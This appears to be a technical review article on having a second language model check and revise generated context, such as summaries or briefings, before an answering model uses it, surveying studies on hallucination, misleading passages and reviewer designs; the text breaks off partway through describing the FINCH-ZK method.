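# Using a second language model to check and revise context before another model answers

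## What is a second-model check on context?

In a second-model check on context, a language model reads and corrects text, such as a summary or background notes, before an answering model uses it. A different model, or the same one in an earlier call, wrote that text. The check matters because a language model answers using only what training stored in its parameters and the text it is given, which is called its context. The context includes the user's request, any standing instructions from the developer, and any supporting material the system has added.

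In *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) write the probability of an output Y as P(Y | C), where C is the context. The model produces Y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all of C and on the tokens before it. The survey divides C into six parts: instructions, outside knowledge, tool descriptions, memory of earlier exchanges, the current state of the user or task, and the user's immediate query.

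In many current systems, models write some of these parts themselves. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes three ways this happens in long tasks. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has the model summarise the history when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, then continues from the summary. An agent may also keep notes in a file and read them back later. A lead agent may hand subtasks to subagents, each of which can work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Models also rewrite users' requests. According to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, an intermediate model in ChatGPT's research feature asks the user clarifying questions and then writes a more detailed prompt for a research model. Text that comes from a model, rather than from the user or a source document, is called generated context.

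### Author, reviewer and answering model

Call the request q. The author model writes generated context c. The reviewer model reads q and c and returns c′, which is the same as c if the reviewer finds nothing to change. The answering model reads q and c′ and produces the answer y:

- author model: c = A(q)
- reviewer model: c′ = R(q, c)
- answering model: y = M(q, c′)

If the reviewer can also consult external evidence e, such as a document, search results or a test result, the middle line becomes c′ = R(q, c, e).

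An experiment has to compare M(q), the answer without any generated context; M(q, c), the answer with unreviewed context; and M(q, c′), the answer with reviewed context. The reviewer's contribution is the difference in quality between M(q, c′) and M(q, c). Studies that only count the errors a reviewer finds measure R's performance but not its effect on M's answers.

Some systems leave q out of the last step. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real chatbot conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction and had a "rewriter" model reword the request that led to the bad answer. A chatbot then received the earlier conversation and the reworded request in place of the original. In the terms used here, the rewriter is an author model with no reviewer after it. If it drops a condition, the chatbot can no longer read that condition in the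 user's latest message, whereas an answering model that reads q beside c′ might still notice the omission.

### Two days in Lisbon

In an invented example, a user in Porto asks for a plan for a two-day train trip to Lisbon that costs under 200 euros and includes no museums. The author model turns this into a briefing with train times, fares, districts to walk in and cheap places to eat. The briefing has two mistakes. It leaves out "no museums", and it gives the return fare as 30 euros when the railway charges 70.

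A reviewer can catch the missing condition by comparing the briefing with the request, even if it knows nothing about Portugal. This comparison won't reveal the wrong fare, because the request mentions no fare and the briefing is consistent with itself. To catch that mistake, the reviewer must either have learned the correct fare in training or have a source such as the railway's price list. If what it learned in training is out of date, it could replace one wrong fare with another.

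The missing condition is an error about the request, while the wrong fare is an error about the world. The two kinds overlap slightly. If the answering model uses the fare in the briefing and plans 165 euros of beds, meals and trams, it will calculate a total of 195 euros for a trip that actually costs 235, so the factual error also causes the plan to break a condition of the request.

Some mistakes also can't be resolved by checking the request or a price list. For example, if it is unclear whether 200 euros covers one traveller or two, the author model may assume one when the user meant two, and only the user can correct that.

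Research papers usually call both kinds of error "hallucination" but distinguish between *factuality*, which means agreement with the world, and *faithfulness*, which means agreement with the input, including instructions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes this distinction. *HalluScan* (2026) uses three categories, one of which is for failures to follow the user's explicit constraints.

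Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, distinguish eleven types of error and measure how well a model detects each. They trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on about 90,000 examples, mostly outputs into which GPT-4o had inserted one error of a known type, and tested it on 2,248 hand-checked examples. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors found, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 71 on omitted information, such as the missing "no museums", 36 on wrongly recalled facts, such as the fare, and 27 on facts wrongly put together. It often labelled the last two types as containing no error.

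That fits the Lisbon example, with two reservations. First, detection scored only 47 on outputs that broke a requirement of the task, such as its length, subject or tone, so having the instruction at hand does not make the comparison easy. Second, a source helps only if it contains the fact in question. When Xu and colleagues added a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to the input, detection of wrongly combined facts rose from 27 to 52, but detection of wrongly recalled facts rose only from 36 to 38. These figures are rough, because there were only 54 and 66 test examples of the two types. The model checked finished outputs, and the experiment did not measure any later answer.

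### What the reviewer checks

A reviewer may check the request, the supporting material or a draft answer, and the terms "review" and "correction" often refer to different checks in different studies.

To check the request, the reviewer compares any rewritten or expanded version with what the user said, and perhaps with what the user meant. In the Lisbon case, it would look for the budget, the train, the two days and the museums. To check the supporting material, it reviews the statements M will rely on, such as fares, timetables and opening hours. Both checks happen before M runs.

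A reviewer can check a draft answer only after M has run once. It reads the finished itinerary and finds, say, a museum on the second morning. This is not strictly a check on context, but it can become one if the system gives the draft and the reviewer's comments back to M for another attempt, since both are then part of that attempt's context.

Most published experiments concern draft answers or finished documents, and their results apply only partly to context. Correcting an answer changes what the user receives, but the effect of correcting context depends on how the answering model would have used the faulty line. It might have ignored the line anyway, or based its whole plan on it.

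### One model or several

One model can fill all three roles in separate calls, or a different model can take each. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call these arrangements same-model and cross-model correction. They point out that a cross-model experiment cannot show whether a model can improve its own responses, because any improvement might come from the other model being better at the task.

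Review by "the same model" can take several forms, depending on whether the reviewer sees how the text was produced. In same-session self-review, the reviewer works in the conversation that produced the text, with all its instructions and false starts. Fresh-session review starts a new conversation, and Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) sets out a procedure for it. After a user and a model produce a document or a piece of code in one session, the user takes out the finished text and discards the conversation. A new session receives only that text and a standard prompt asking about factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and missing content. The findings are then used to revise the text.

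Such a reviewer does not receive the request, so in the notation above it computes R(c) rather than R(q, c). It might flag an odd fare, but it has no access to the user's instruction to avoid museums. Prompting it to check for important omissions does not help much when only the discarded conversation shows what was important.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, treats the reviewer's access to the original request as a separate variable. The study used 30 software artifacts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors, and ten review conditions. Some reviewers worked in the original session, some in a fresh session of the same model, and some were different models. Some of the fresh-session and cross-model reviewers received the request with the artifact, and others received only the artifact. If a fresh-session reviewer sees only the artifact and a different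 model also sees the request, either the model or the information could explain a difference in their results. Song notes that even when the information is the same, a different model differs in ability as well as independence. The study scored reviewers on the planted errors they found, not on any answer produced afterwards.

### Verification, critique, revision and reflection

Four words for what a reviewer does need fixed meanings, since papers use them loosely.

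*Verification* means judging whether a text, or a claim in it, is correct, without changing the text. A clear example is Vera, a model introduced in *VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and trained on about seven million true and false commonsense statements. It reads a statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how plausible the statement is, relying only on its parameters. The paper contrasts this with fact verification, which tests a claim against evidence from a collection of texts. One would want such evidence to check a train fare.

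A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong with a text. "The briefing omits the user's condition about museums" is a more useful critique than "the briefing could be more complete". A *revision* is a change to the text. The reviewer may revise after a critique or write a new version without one, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. With direct refinement, the output doesn't show why a line changed.

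*Reflection*, the loosest of the four terms, here means prompting a model to reconsider an existing text and keep or change it. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a single model critiquing and then revising its own solution. The paper's critique prompt tells the model to acknowledge a correct solution as correct. Without an option like this, a model asked to find faults may report some that aren't there.

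### Where the designs came from

An author model and an answering model worked together before anyone put a reviewer between them. In generated knowledge prompting, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, introduced, GPT-3 wrote up to 20 short statements for each question. For a question about how many wings penguins have, a good statement would be that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. A second model then tried the question alone and with each statement in turn, and gave the answer in which it had the highest confidence:

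- answer = the choice a that maximises, over all statements k, P(a | k, q)

With the 11-billion-parameter model T5 answering, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on a test of numerical common sense and from 44.9% to 55.0% on grade-school science. But the selection rule is based on confidence rather than truth, so it can choose a false statement that strongly favors one answer. Liu and colleagues had two experts label a sample of selected statements that had turned a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. The experts judged 83% factually correct and 13% harmful. Of the harmful statements that had misled the answering model, 86% were false. A reviewer could catch such statements, and filtering machine-written statements of this kind was one of the intended uses of Vera, which appeared later.

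Another line of work used reflection to improve answers. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an output, give feedback that named specific passages and remedies, and rewrite the output using all earlier drafts and feedback, for up to four rounds. By human judgment and automatic measures, the results were better on most of the seven tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 in dialogue, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

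*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three components. An Actor attempts a task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model writes a note on what went wrong. The Actor reads this note on its next attempt, from a memory that usually holds one to three notes. The notes are generated context, so Reflexion is closer to the subject of this report than Self-Refine, but no component reviews them. With a simple rule for spotting failed attempts, the system completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, the Evaluator compared each answer with the correct one to determine whether the system should try again. Kamoi and colleagues call this test unrealistic because a system that already had the correct answers would not need to reflect.

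The pattern still spread quickly, and Mei and colleagues list fourteen self-refinement methods, including Self-Refine. The pattern has since changed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, found that almost every new system in its collection ties the critique to an external signal, such as the result of running the code or a retrieved document, and that papers on self-correction without such a signal have become rare.

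## How does a mistake in the context change the answer?

An error in the context damages an answer when the answering model relies on it and the answer changes as a result. In the Lisbon example, the briefing understates the return fare, the answering model uses that figure, and the plan goes over budget. A reviewer only corrects the context, so removing an error doesn't help if the answering model would have ignored it or reached the same answer anyway.

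Suppose that 10 out of 100 briefings contain a wrong fare, that the answering model uses the wrong fare in six of them, and that four of those six plans exceed the budget as a result. A reviewer that found every wrong fare would correct ten briefings but keep only four more plans within budget.

### Why a correction may not change the answer

The answering model may disregard a mistake in the context if it learned the right fact in training. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that in earlier tests on five model families, models tended to keep their own answers about famous subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and to follow a contradicting document about obscure ones. Corrections should therefore matter most for obscure facts, which a reviewer without external evidence is also least likely to know. The prompt also matters, since when eight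 models were instructed to answer only from a document containing a wrong answer, they gave that answer in 97.8% of cases on average.

The right information may also appear elsewhere in the context. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with five Wikipedia pages per question, at least one of which contained the answer, and compared the original pages with shortened or reworded versions. One method cut each page to a snippet of about 100 words, which kept the answer in only 52.8% of the pages known to contain it. Qwen 3.5 9B still answered 60.7% of questions correctly from the snippets, compared with 81.3% from the full pages and 40.0% with no pages. It could answer some questions without the pages, and other pages in the set supplied some of the remaining answers. The snippets left out text rather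 than adding false text, but the result shows that a model can still answer many questions correctly when its context is badly damaged.

Sometimes the answer does not depend on the faulty line. If the budget were 300 euros, the wrong fare would make the stated total wrong, but the plan would still be affordable.

A correction can also fail because the context still contains a conclusion based on the error. If a reviewer corrects the fare from 30 to 70 euros but leaves in a line that puts the total at 195, the answering model may repeat that total. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested a similar situation by having a model reason from a passage edited, for example, to change someone's birthplace. They then restored the original passage and asked for a final answer with the old reasoning still in the context. Three models followed the restored passage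 in only 10% to 24% of cases when they continued directly from the old reasoning. They followed it in 41% to 78% of cases when a new call gave them the same reasoning and passage as ordinary input, with the passage last.

In another of their tests, models had answered wrongly after reasoning from passages that lacked the necessary facts. Writing new reasoning from the right passages corrected 43% to 61% of these answers. Adding the right passages but keeping the old reasoning corrected at most 23% when the model continued from that reasoning, and at most 49% in a new call. A reviewer that corrects a fact should therefore also revise whatever the author model derived from the uncorrected version.

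It is hard to tell from a model's explanation whether the model relied on an error. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two different prompts. The two explanations had an average text similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for explanations of the same answer and 0.14 for explanations of unrelated questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. A more dependable test is to run the answering model with and without the error and compare the answers.

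### True statements that mislead

A context can lead to a wrong answer even when every statement in it is true. For example, a briefing might correctly list a one-way ticket to Lisbon at 35 euros, and the answering model might then budget 35 euros for the whole journey.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, measured how often this happens. Their dataset, MisleadQA, has 959 multiple-choice questions. Each offers a correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "insufficient information", and comes with three short passages. Take a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015:

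- The correct passage states the wage for 2015.
- The out-of-scope passage states the wage for 2016, and says that it applies to 2016.
- The false passage gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015.

The out-of-scope and false passages thus support the same wrong answer. For other questions, the out-of-scope passage is about a different place, or about a different person or thing with the same name.

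Six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters first answered the questions without any passage. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly, between 388 and 512 per model, and measured how often adding a passage made it switch to the wrong answer that the passage supported. The out-of-scope passage alone caused this switch in 29.3% of cases, and the false passage alone in 75.4%.

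The first figure depends heavily on one model, OLMo-2-13B, which switched in 72.8% of cases, while the other five ranged from 16% to 26%. Some of the initial correct answers were probably lucky guesses. On a sample of 200 questions, the researchers put the answer options in three different orders and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three. This lowered the switching rate from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope passages and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false passages.

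Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one, which then misled the models in only 0.9% of cases, but false passages still misled them in 21.0%. This is probably because a statement about 2015 and a statement about 2016 can both be true, so the answering model only has to pick the one that matches the question. Two different wages for 2015 contradict each other, and nothing in the passages shows which is right. The false passage misled the models in 38.1% of cases when it came before the correct passage and in 3.9% when it came after. Both passages followed the question, so the first passage's advantage could have come from being first or from being closest to the question.

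Wang and colleagues found that models were misled less often by a passage about something else when they recognised that it didn't apply to the question, but recognition did not fully protect them. The models were asked in separate calls whether each passage applied. They recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as inapplicable, even though every passage stated its year, place or subject outright. They chose the wrong answer for 20.3% of the questions whose out-of-scope passage they judged inapplicable, compared with 66.1% of those whose passage they judged applicable. Because the judgement and the answer came from different calls, a model may have noticed the mismatch in one and missed it in the other.

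The passages were single sentences, and the models did not reason before answering. In longer documents the year or place may be several paragraphs away from the figure, which would make a mismatch harder to notice. Larger models, or models that reason first, might do better.

### Telling the model to stay faithful to the context

Instead of using a reviewer, one can instruct the answering model, which takes less compute. Wang and colleagues told the same models to answer only from applicable context, not to correct it from their own knowledge, and to abstain if applicable context was missing or contradictory.

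| Passages supplied | Outcome | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | Wrong answer supported by the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Out-of-scope only | Correct answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Out-of-scope only | Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False only | Wrong answer supported by the passage | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct only | Correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
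| Correct and out-of-scope | Correct answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Correct and false | Abstained | 1.7% | 44.5% |

When the models had only an out-of-scope passage, the instruction halved the number of misled answers. It also removed most of the correct ones, because the models abstained on questions they could have answered from memory. The prompt told them to do this, and abstaining may be better if the system can then fetch another document. The loss of about seven points when the models had only the correct passage is harder to justify, since that passage contained everything they needed.

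The instruction did little when the false passage appeared alone. The model was instructed to trust any applicable passage, and a false statement about the right year is applicable. When the correct and false passages appeared together, the models should have abstained every time but did so in fewer than half of cases. Such an instruction is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the false passage.

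### Generated passages against retrieved ones

When passages conflict, the wrong one may come from a model and the right one from a document. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this case in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each write a background passage for every question, then paired it with the top-ranked Wikipedia passage, keeping the two about the same length. They kept only the questions where the two passages led the model to different answers and just one answer was correct. The model then answered those questions again with both passages, in random order.

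When only the generated passage was right, the models answered 71% to 95% of questions correctly. When only the retrieved passage was right, they managed 15% to 22%, although each had answered all of these questions correctly from the retrieved passage alone. To measure the preference, the researchers took g, the share of answers that matched the generated passage's answer, and r, the share that matched the retrieved passage's answer:

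- preference = (g − r) / (g + r)

The score runs from −1, if the model always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, if it always follows the generated one. The ideal score is −1 on questions where only the retrieved passage was right, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 on such questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The models also favored passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own.

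Tan and colleagues examined three possible causes of the preference for generated passages over retrieved ones. Agreement with what the model learned in training was not the main cause, because the preference hardly changed when they kept only questions for which the model's unaided answer differed from both passages' answers. Similarity to the question mattered more. Generated passages shared about twice as many words with the question as retrieved ones on one of the two question sets, and the preference grew with the gap. Completeness also mattered. Retrieval systems cut articles into pieces of fixed length, while a model writes a complete passage. When the researchers cut longer generated passages to the same length, GPT-3.5's preference fell from 0.75 to 0.48 on Natural Questions, but only from 0.64 to 0.57 on the other set. Whether the cut came in the middle of a sentence made little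 difference.

For about 8% to 9% of the questions in each set, only the retrieved passage was right. The experiment therefore shows how models handle conflicting passages, but gives little evidence of how often generated passages spoil answers overall.

Later tests of this preference gave mixed results. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a true passage written by a human and a false one written by the model itself. The models followed the true passage in 67% to 81% of cases, but the false passages were paraphrases of human ones with the answer swapped, so they were not tailored to the question. When GPT-3.5 wrote passages directly from a question and its answer, it preferred them to the human ones in 86% of cases on one dataset and 75% on another, even though both passages were correct.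 Llama 2 showed no consistent preference, and this part of the study used only 100 passages.

Ross and colleagues also found no general preference for machine-written text. Their four answering models did about as well with a language model's version as with one from a simpler method, as long as both kept the answer. But all the versions came from the same source pages, and the study did not test a right passage against a wrong one.

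The original conflict test gave much the same result with newer models. In *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 and Mistral 7B a correct retrieved passage and an incorrect generated one, and the models answered only 14% to 19% of questions correctly. When a rewriting model first restated the retrieved material to address the question, accuracy rose to between 66% and 77%. The rewriter also selected the relevant facts, and its training favored rewrites that had led to correct answers, so style was not the only thing that changed. About 9% of the facts in the trained rewriter's output had no support in the retrieved passages.

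These results suggest that models favor text that answers the question directly, whoever wrote it. Generated context usually does, because the model that writes it is given the request. An error in a generated briefing may therefore affect the answer more than a correct but less direct statement in an accompanying source document.

### Does added context help at all?

Extra context can correct an answer or make it wrong, even when nobody has planted an error in it. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) took questions with several sentences of background and inserted text after one sentence at a time. The inserted text was either blank spaces, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase of it, or an explanation of it by the answering model or a larger model, GPT-5.4-Mini. The models that wrote the explanations saw the background but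 not the question or the answer options. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered medical questions, general exam questions and fact-checking questions.

The basic control was the original text with nothing inserted. Blank spaces served as a further comparison, because they give a model more computation but no information. For each method, the researchers separated the answers that the insertion corrected from those it broke:

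- new accuracy = original accuracy + share corrected − share broken

They also tested whether an insertion moved the model towards the right answer or merely disturbed it. For every question they calculated a margin, which is positive when the model answers correctly:

- margin = log P(correct option) − log P(most probable wrong option)

They then chose the direction of each change in the margin at random, keeping its size the same, and repeated this 1,000 times. For example, an insertion that raises the margin from −0.3 to 0.2 corrects the answer. With the direction reversed, the margin would fall to −0.8 and the answer would stay wrong. A method passed if it corrected more answers than expected from these random changes, without also breaking more.

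On the medical questions, the larger model's explanations raised accuracy for six of the seven models, by 2.0 to 9.3 points. The answering model's own explanations raised it for five, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. But across all 21 combinations of model and dataset, the larger model's explanations passed the direction test in only eight, the self-written ones in six, and blank spaces and copied sentences in four each.

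The test is stricter than a comparison of accuracy. The largest gain on the medical questions, from 45.7% to 55.0% for Gemma 3 4B, failed it because the explanations made more correct answers wrong than random changes of the same size would have. They corrected 14.1% of answers and made 4.7% wrong, which is still a useful gain on those questions, but the model lost one correct answer for every three it gained. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many predictions change. For one 7-billion-parameter model on the exam questions, explanations from the larger model changed accuracy by 0.1 points but changed the prediction at 19.1% of the positions tried.

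No reviewer checked the inserted explanations, so the experiment can't show whether review would have prevented the losses. It does show that a study of reviewed context should count both the answers the context corrects and those it makes wrong. Yu and colleagues tried to use features such as sentence length, word overlap and negation to predict where an insertion would help or harm, but did no better than chance.

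### What to look for besides falsehood

A reviewer that checks only whether each statement is true would pass every out-of-scope passage in MisleadQA. It also has to check that each statement's scope matches the request, including the person or thing, the place, the date and, for a fare, whether it is one-way or return. Deleting a statement that does not apply is probably safer than adding a warning, since models sometimes followed passages that they had separately judged inapplicable. In System 2 Attention, a model makes this kind of deletion by rewriting the context without irrelevant material before answering.

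Irrelevant pages can lower accuracy even when nothing in the context supports a particular wrong answer. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 answered 87.6% of questions correctly from the one page known to contain the answer, but only 81.3% when four other retrieved pages were added. Length does not explain the drop, because the model scored 87.7% with five copies of the right page. Mistral Nemo fell further, from 84.8% to 73.9%, but it also lost four points with the five copies, so length explains part of its decline. Cutting context can also remove the answer, as happened with the snippets, which lost nearly half the answers.

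The reviewer also has to compare passages with one another, because the answering model may follow a false passage even when the context includes a correct one. Position and repetition can decide which passage it follows. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models prefer some types of source to others, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse the preference. Repeated paraphrases can even override what a model learned in training, according to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026). If an author model mentions the 30-euro fare in the introduction, the timetable and the budget, the answering model may use that fare instead of the correct one, which appears only once,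 in a line from the railway's price list. The reviewer would need to correct all three mentions and recalculate the total. If it has no price list and finds two different fares, it can't settle the conflict by choosing the more frequent one, and should look up the fare or tell the answering model that the fare is uncertain.

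## How does a reviewer model find and fix errors in generated context?

A reviewer model finds errors by comparing the context with what it learned in training, the user's request, other models' answers, or external evidence such as a price list. It then deletes or rewrites whatever fails the comparison. Several of the best-known procedures date from 2023 and were tested on models that are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. Papers from 2026 still build on the designs, and in some newer experiments researchers clean the context first and then evaluate the final answer.

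### Filtering out implausible statements

The simplest reviewer only decides which statements to keep. Liu and colleagues added one to generated knowledge prompting by placing Vera, their plausibility model, between the author model and the answering model. For each statement, Vera computes a raw score z and converts it into a plausibility s:

- s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

T is a constant that the researchers fitted on separate data to correct Vera's overconfidence. With a good T, about 80% of the statements that score 0.8 should be true. The filter keeps every statement that scores above 0.5, which is the same as keeping every statement with z above 0. T therefore doesn't affect which statements are kept at this cut-off, although it would at a stricter one.

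The answering model was UnifiedQA-large, and the statements came from either GPT-3 or Rainier, a model built to write them. The figures are average accuracies over several sets of commonsense questions:

| Author model | No statements | Unfiltered statements | Filtered statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.45% | 67.44% | 70.67% |
| Rainier | 60.45% | 61.78% | 64.88% |

Few studies of review make this full comparison of M(q), M(q, c) and M(q, c′). Filtering added about three points for each author model and helped on every set of questions. For Rainier, it more than tripled the gain over answering without statements. Vera has about 5 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, so a reviewer can be smaller than the author model and still help.

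Vera's input doesn't include the question, so it would pass a true statement about the wrong year, and it can't detect missing information. It also covers only common sense. Its designers excluded encyclopedic facts, such as which city is a country's capital, but Vera still returns a score for them. Its score for a train fare would be weak evidence that the fare is correct.

Vera makes mistakes even within its scope. Liu and colleagues collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had reported online and wrote a correct version of each. Vera caught 74% of the errors, and 91% of the statements it marked as false were false. It correctly gave a low score, 0.04, to the claim that a marble would sink in mercury because it is less dense, but wrongly gave 0.86 to the claim that a lunar eclipse can come the day after a solar one.

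### Removing text that could mislead

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had the answering model clean its own prompt. In a first call, the model receives the whole prompt x and returns x′, which should contain the question and only the useful part of the rest. In a second call, it answers from x′ alone:

- cleaned prompt: x′ = S2A(x)
- answer: y = M(x′)

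One prompt asked which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar, and added that the user thought it was Johnny Depp but wasn't sure. Llama 2 70B agreed that it was Depp, but correctly answered Keanu Reeves when it first rewrote the prompt without the suggestion. On 200 prompts with right or wrong suggestions, this rewriting step raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model reached when the researchers left the suggestions out themselves. On mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. The researchers inserted the misleading sentences from templates, so those sentences were probably easier to recognise than stray material in a real briefing.

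The procedure filters out opinion and irrelevant text but does not check facts. A wrong fare is relevant and looks neutral, so the model would copy it into x′. The wording of the prompt can also cause the model to drop useful context. The prompt for factual questions excludes the user's "bias/preference", which could remove a request such as "no museums". For the mathematics problems, Weston and Sukhbaatar used a different prompt to extract everything related to the question, and that would suit a travel briefing better. They also noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem.

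Later work has tried other ways of selecting what the answering model reads. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses summaries tailored to the question and a filter that uses a model's internal signals instead of a prompt.

### Removing faulty steps or rewriting them

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested cleaning on text that models had written, and measured the final answer. They gave models a problem together with a wrong solution by another model or an earlier run of the same one. The wrong solution usually lowered accuracy, even though the prompt told the model to verify it first. The researchers then had six open-weight models clean the solution before answering, in one of two ways:

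- In *revision*, the model rewrote the solution to improve it.
- In *filtering*, the model first outlined a strategy for the problem without using the solution, then kept only the steps that were correct and useful for that strategy.

Averaged over the six models, accuracy was:

| What the model received | Competition mathematics (21 problems) | Graduate-level science (132) | Code reasoning (211) |
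|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 59.2% | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| Problem and wrong solution | 43.3% | 33.1% | 51.2% |
| Problem and revised solution | 59.3% | 36.0% | 62.2% |
| Problem and filtered solution | 57.5% | 54.4% | 60.9% |

On the science questions, filtering undid nearly all of the damage and revision very little. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model revising a wrong solution is still influenced by it and so fails to correct deep mistakes, whereas the filter can use a strategy the solution has not affected. That is plausible, but the filter both deleted text and thought about the problem afresh, and the experiment did not test these changes separately. Revision also did slightly better than filtering on mathematics and code.

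On average, neither method clearly beat giving the model the problem alone. A reviewer could discard any solution labeled as wrong, but in practice solutions have no such labels, and discarding all of them would also remove the correct ones, which generally raised accuracy. The experiment also used difficult problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Newer models may benefit less from cleaning, since one wrong solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by at most about six points on any of four mathematics sets. The cleaning experiment did not include those two models.

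### Asking separate questions about each claim

A model may repeat a false claim when it rereads its own text but answer correctly when asked about the same fact alone. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure on this difference. It has four steps, all by the same model:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
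2. It reads the request and the draft, and writes questions that would test the draft's facts.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago, and the final list left her out. In the main experiments, which used Llama 65B, only about 17% of the people the model listed in response to such requests were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

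The main design choice is what the model sees in the third step. In the *joint* version, it writes and answers the questions in one call with the draft in view. In the *factored* version, it answers each question in a separate call, without the draft or the other answers. The *factor+revise* version also compares each answer with the draft in a separate call and marks any inconsistency before the rewrite.

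Dhuliawala and colleagues compared these versions on short biographies, using an automatic checker with access to retrieved text. The checker found support for 55.9% of the facts in the drafts, 60.8% after the joint version, 63.7% after the factored version and 71.4% after factor+revise. Factor+revise also reduced the average number of facts per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the support rates suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8.

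The loss was larger on lists of people by profession and birthplace. The best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. A briefing revised this way might be less useful than the original if the answering model needs the missing names and can't recall them.

Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final items were correct when the factored version asked open questions such as "Where was this person born?", compared with 19% when it asked yes/no questions. The test had only 55 lists, but the researchers also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained.

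Chain-of-Verification corrects a draft answer, and the experiments did not pass the result to another model. The procedure could also be used on generated context, since a briefing consists largely of factual claims too. However, it may miss a condition omitted from the draft, because its questions come mostly from claims the draft makes. And if the model has learned a wrong fact, its separate answer to a question will probably repeat it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the procedure may confirm wrong answers in this way, especially in fields such as engineering where details change, and combines it with retrieved documents.

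### Comparing a text with other models' answers

A reviewer can also look for disagreement among models. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, call their system FINCH-ZK. "Zero-knowledge" means only that it uses no outside source. It takes a request and a finished response, and works as follows:

1. It rewords the request in several ways and collects answers, ten in the standard version, from a mixture of models.
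2. It splits the response into sentences.
3. A judge model compares every sentence with every answer, and gives 0 if the answer supports the sentence, 1 if the answer contradicts it and 0.5 if the answer doesn't settle the matter.
4. An "improver" model rewrites each suspect sentence, using a summary of the problem and the contradicting evidence.
5. The improver then rewrites the whole response with some of the collected answers in view, to make it coherent and complete.

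The score of a sentence b is a weighted average over the answers, where sⱼ is the judge's mark for answer j and wⱼ is the weight that the system gives that answer:

- score(b) = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

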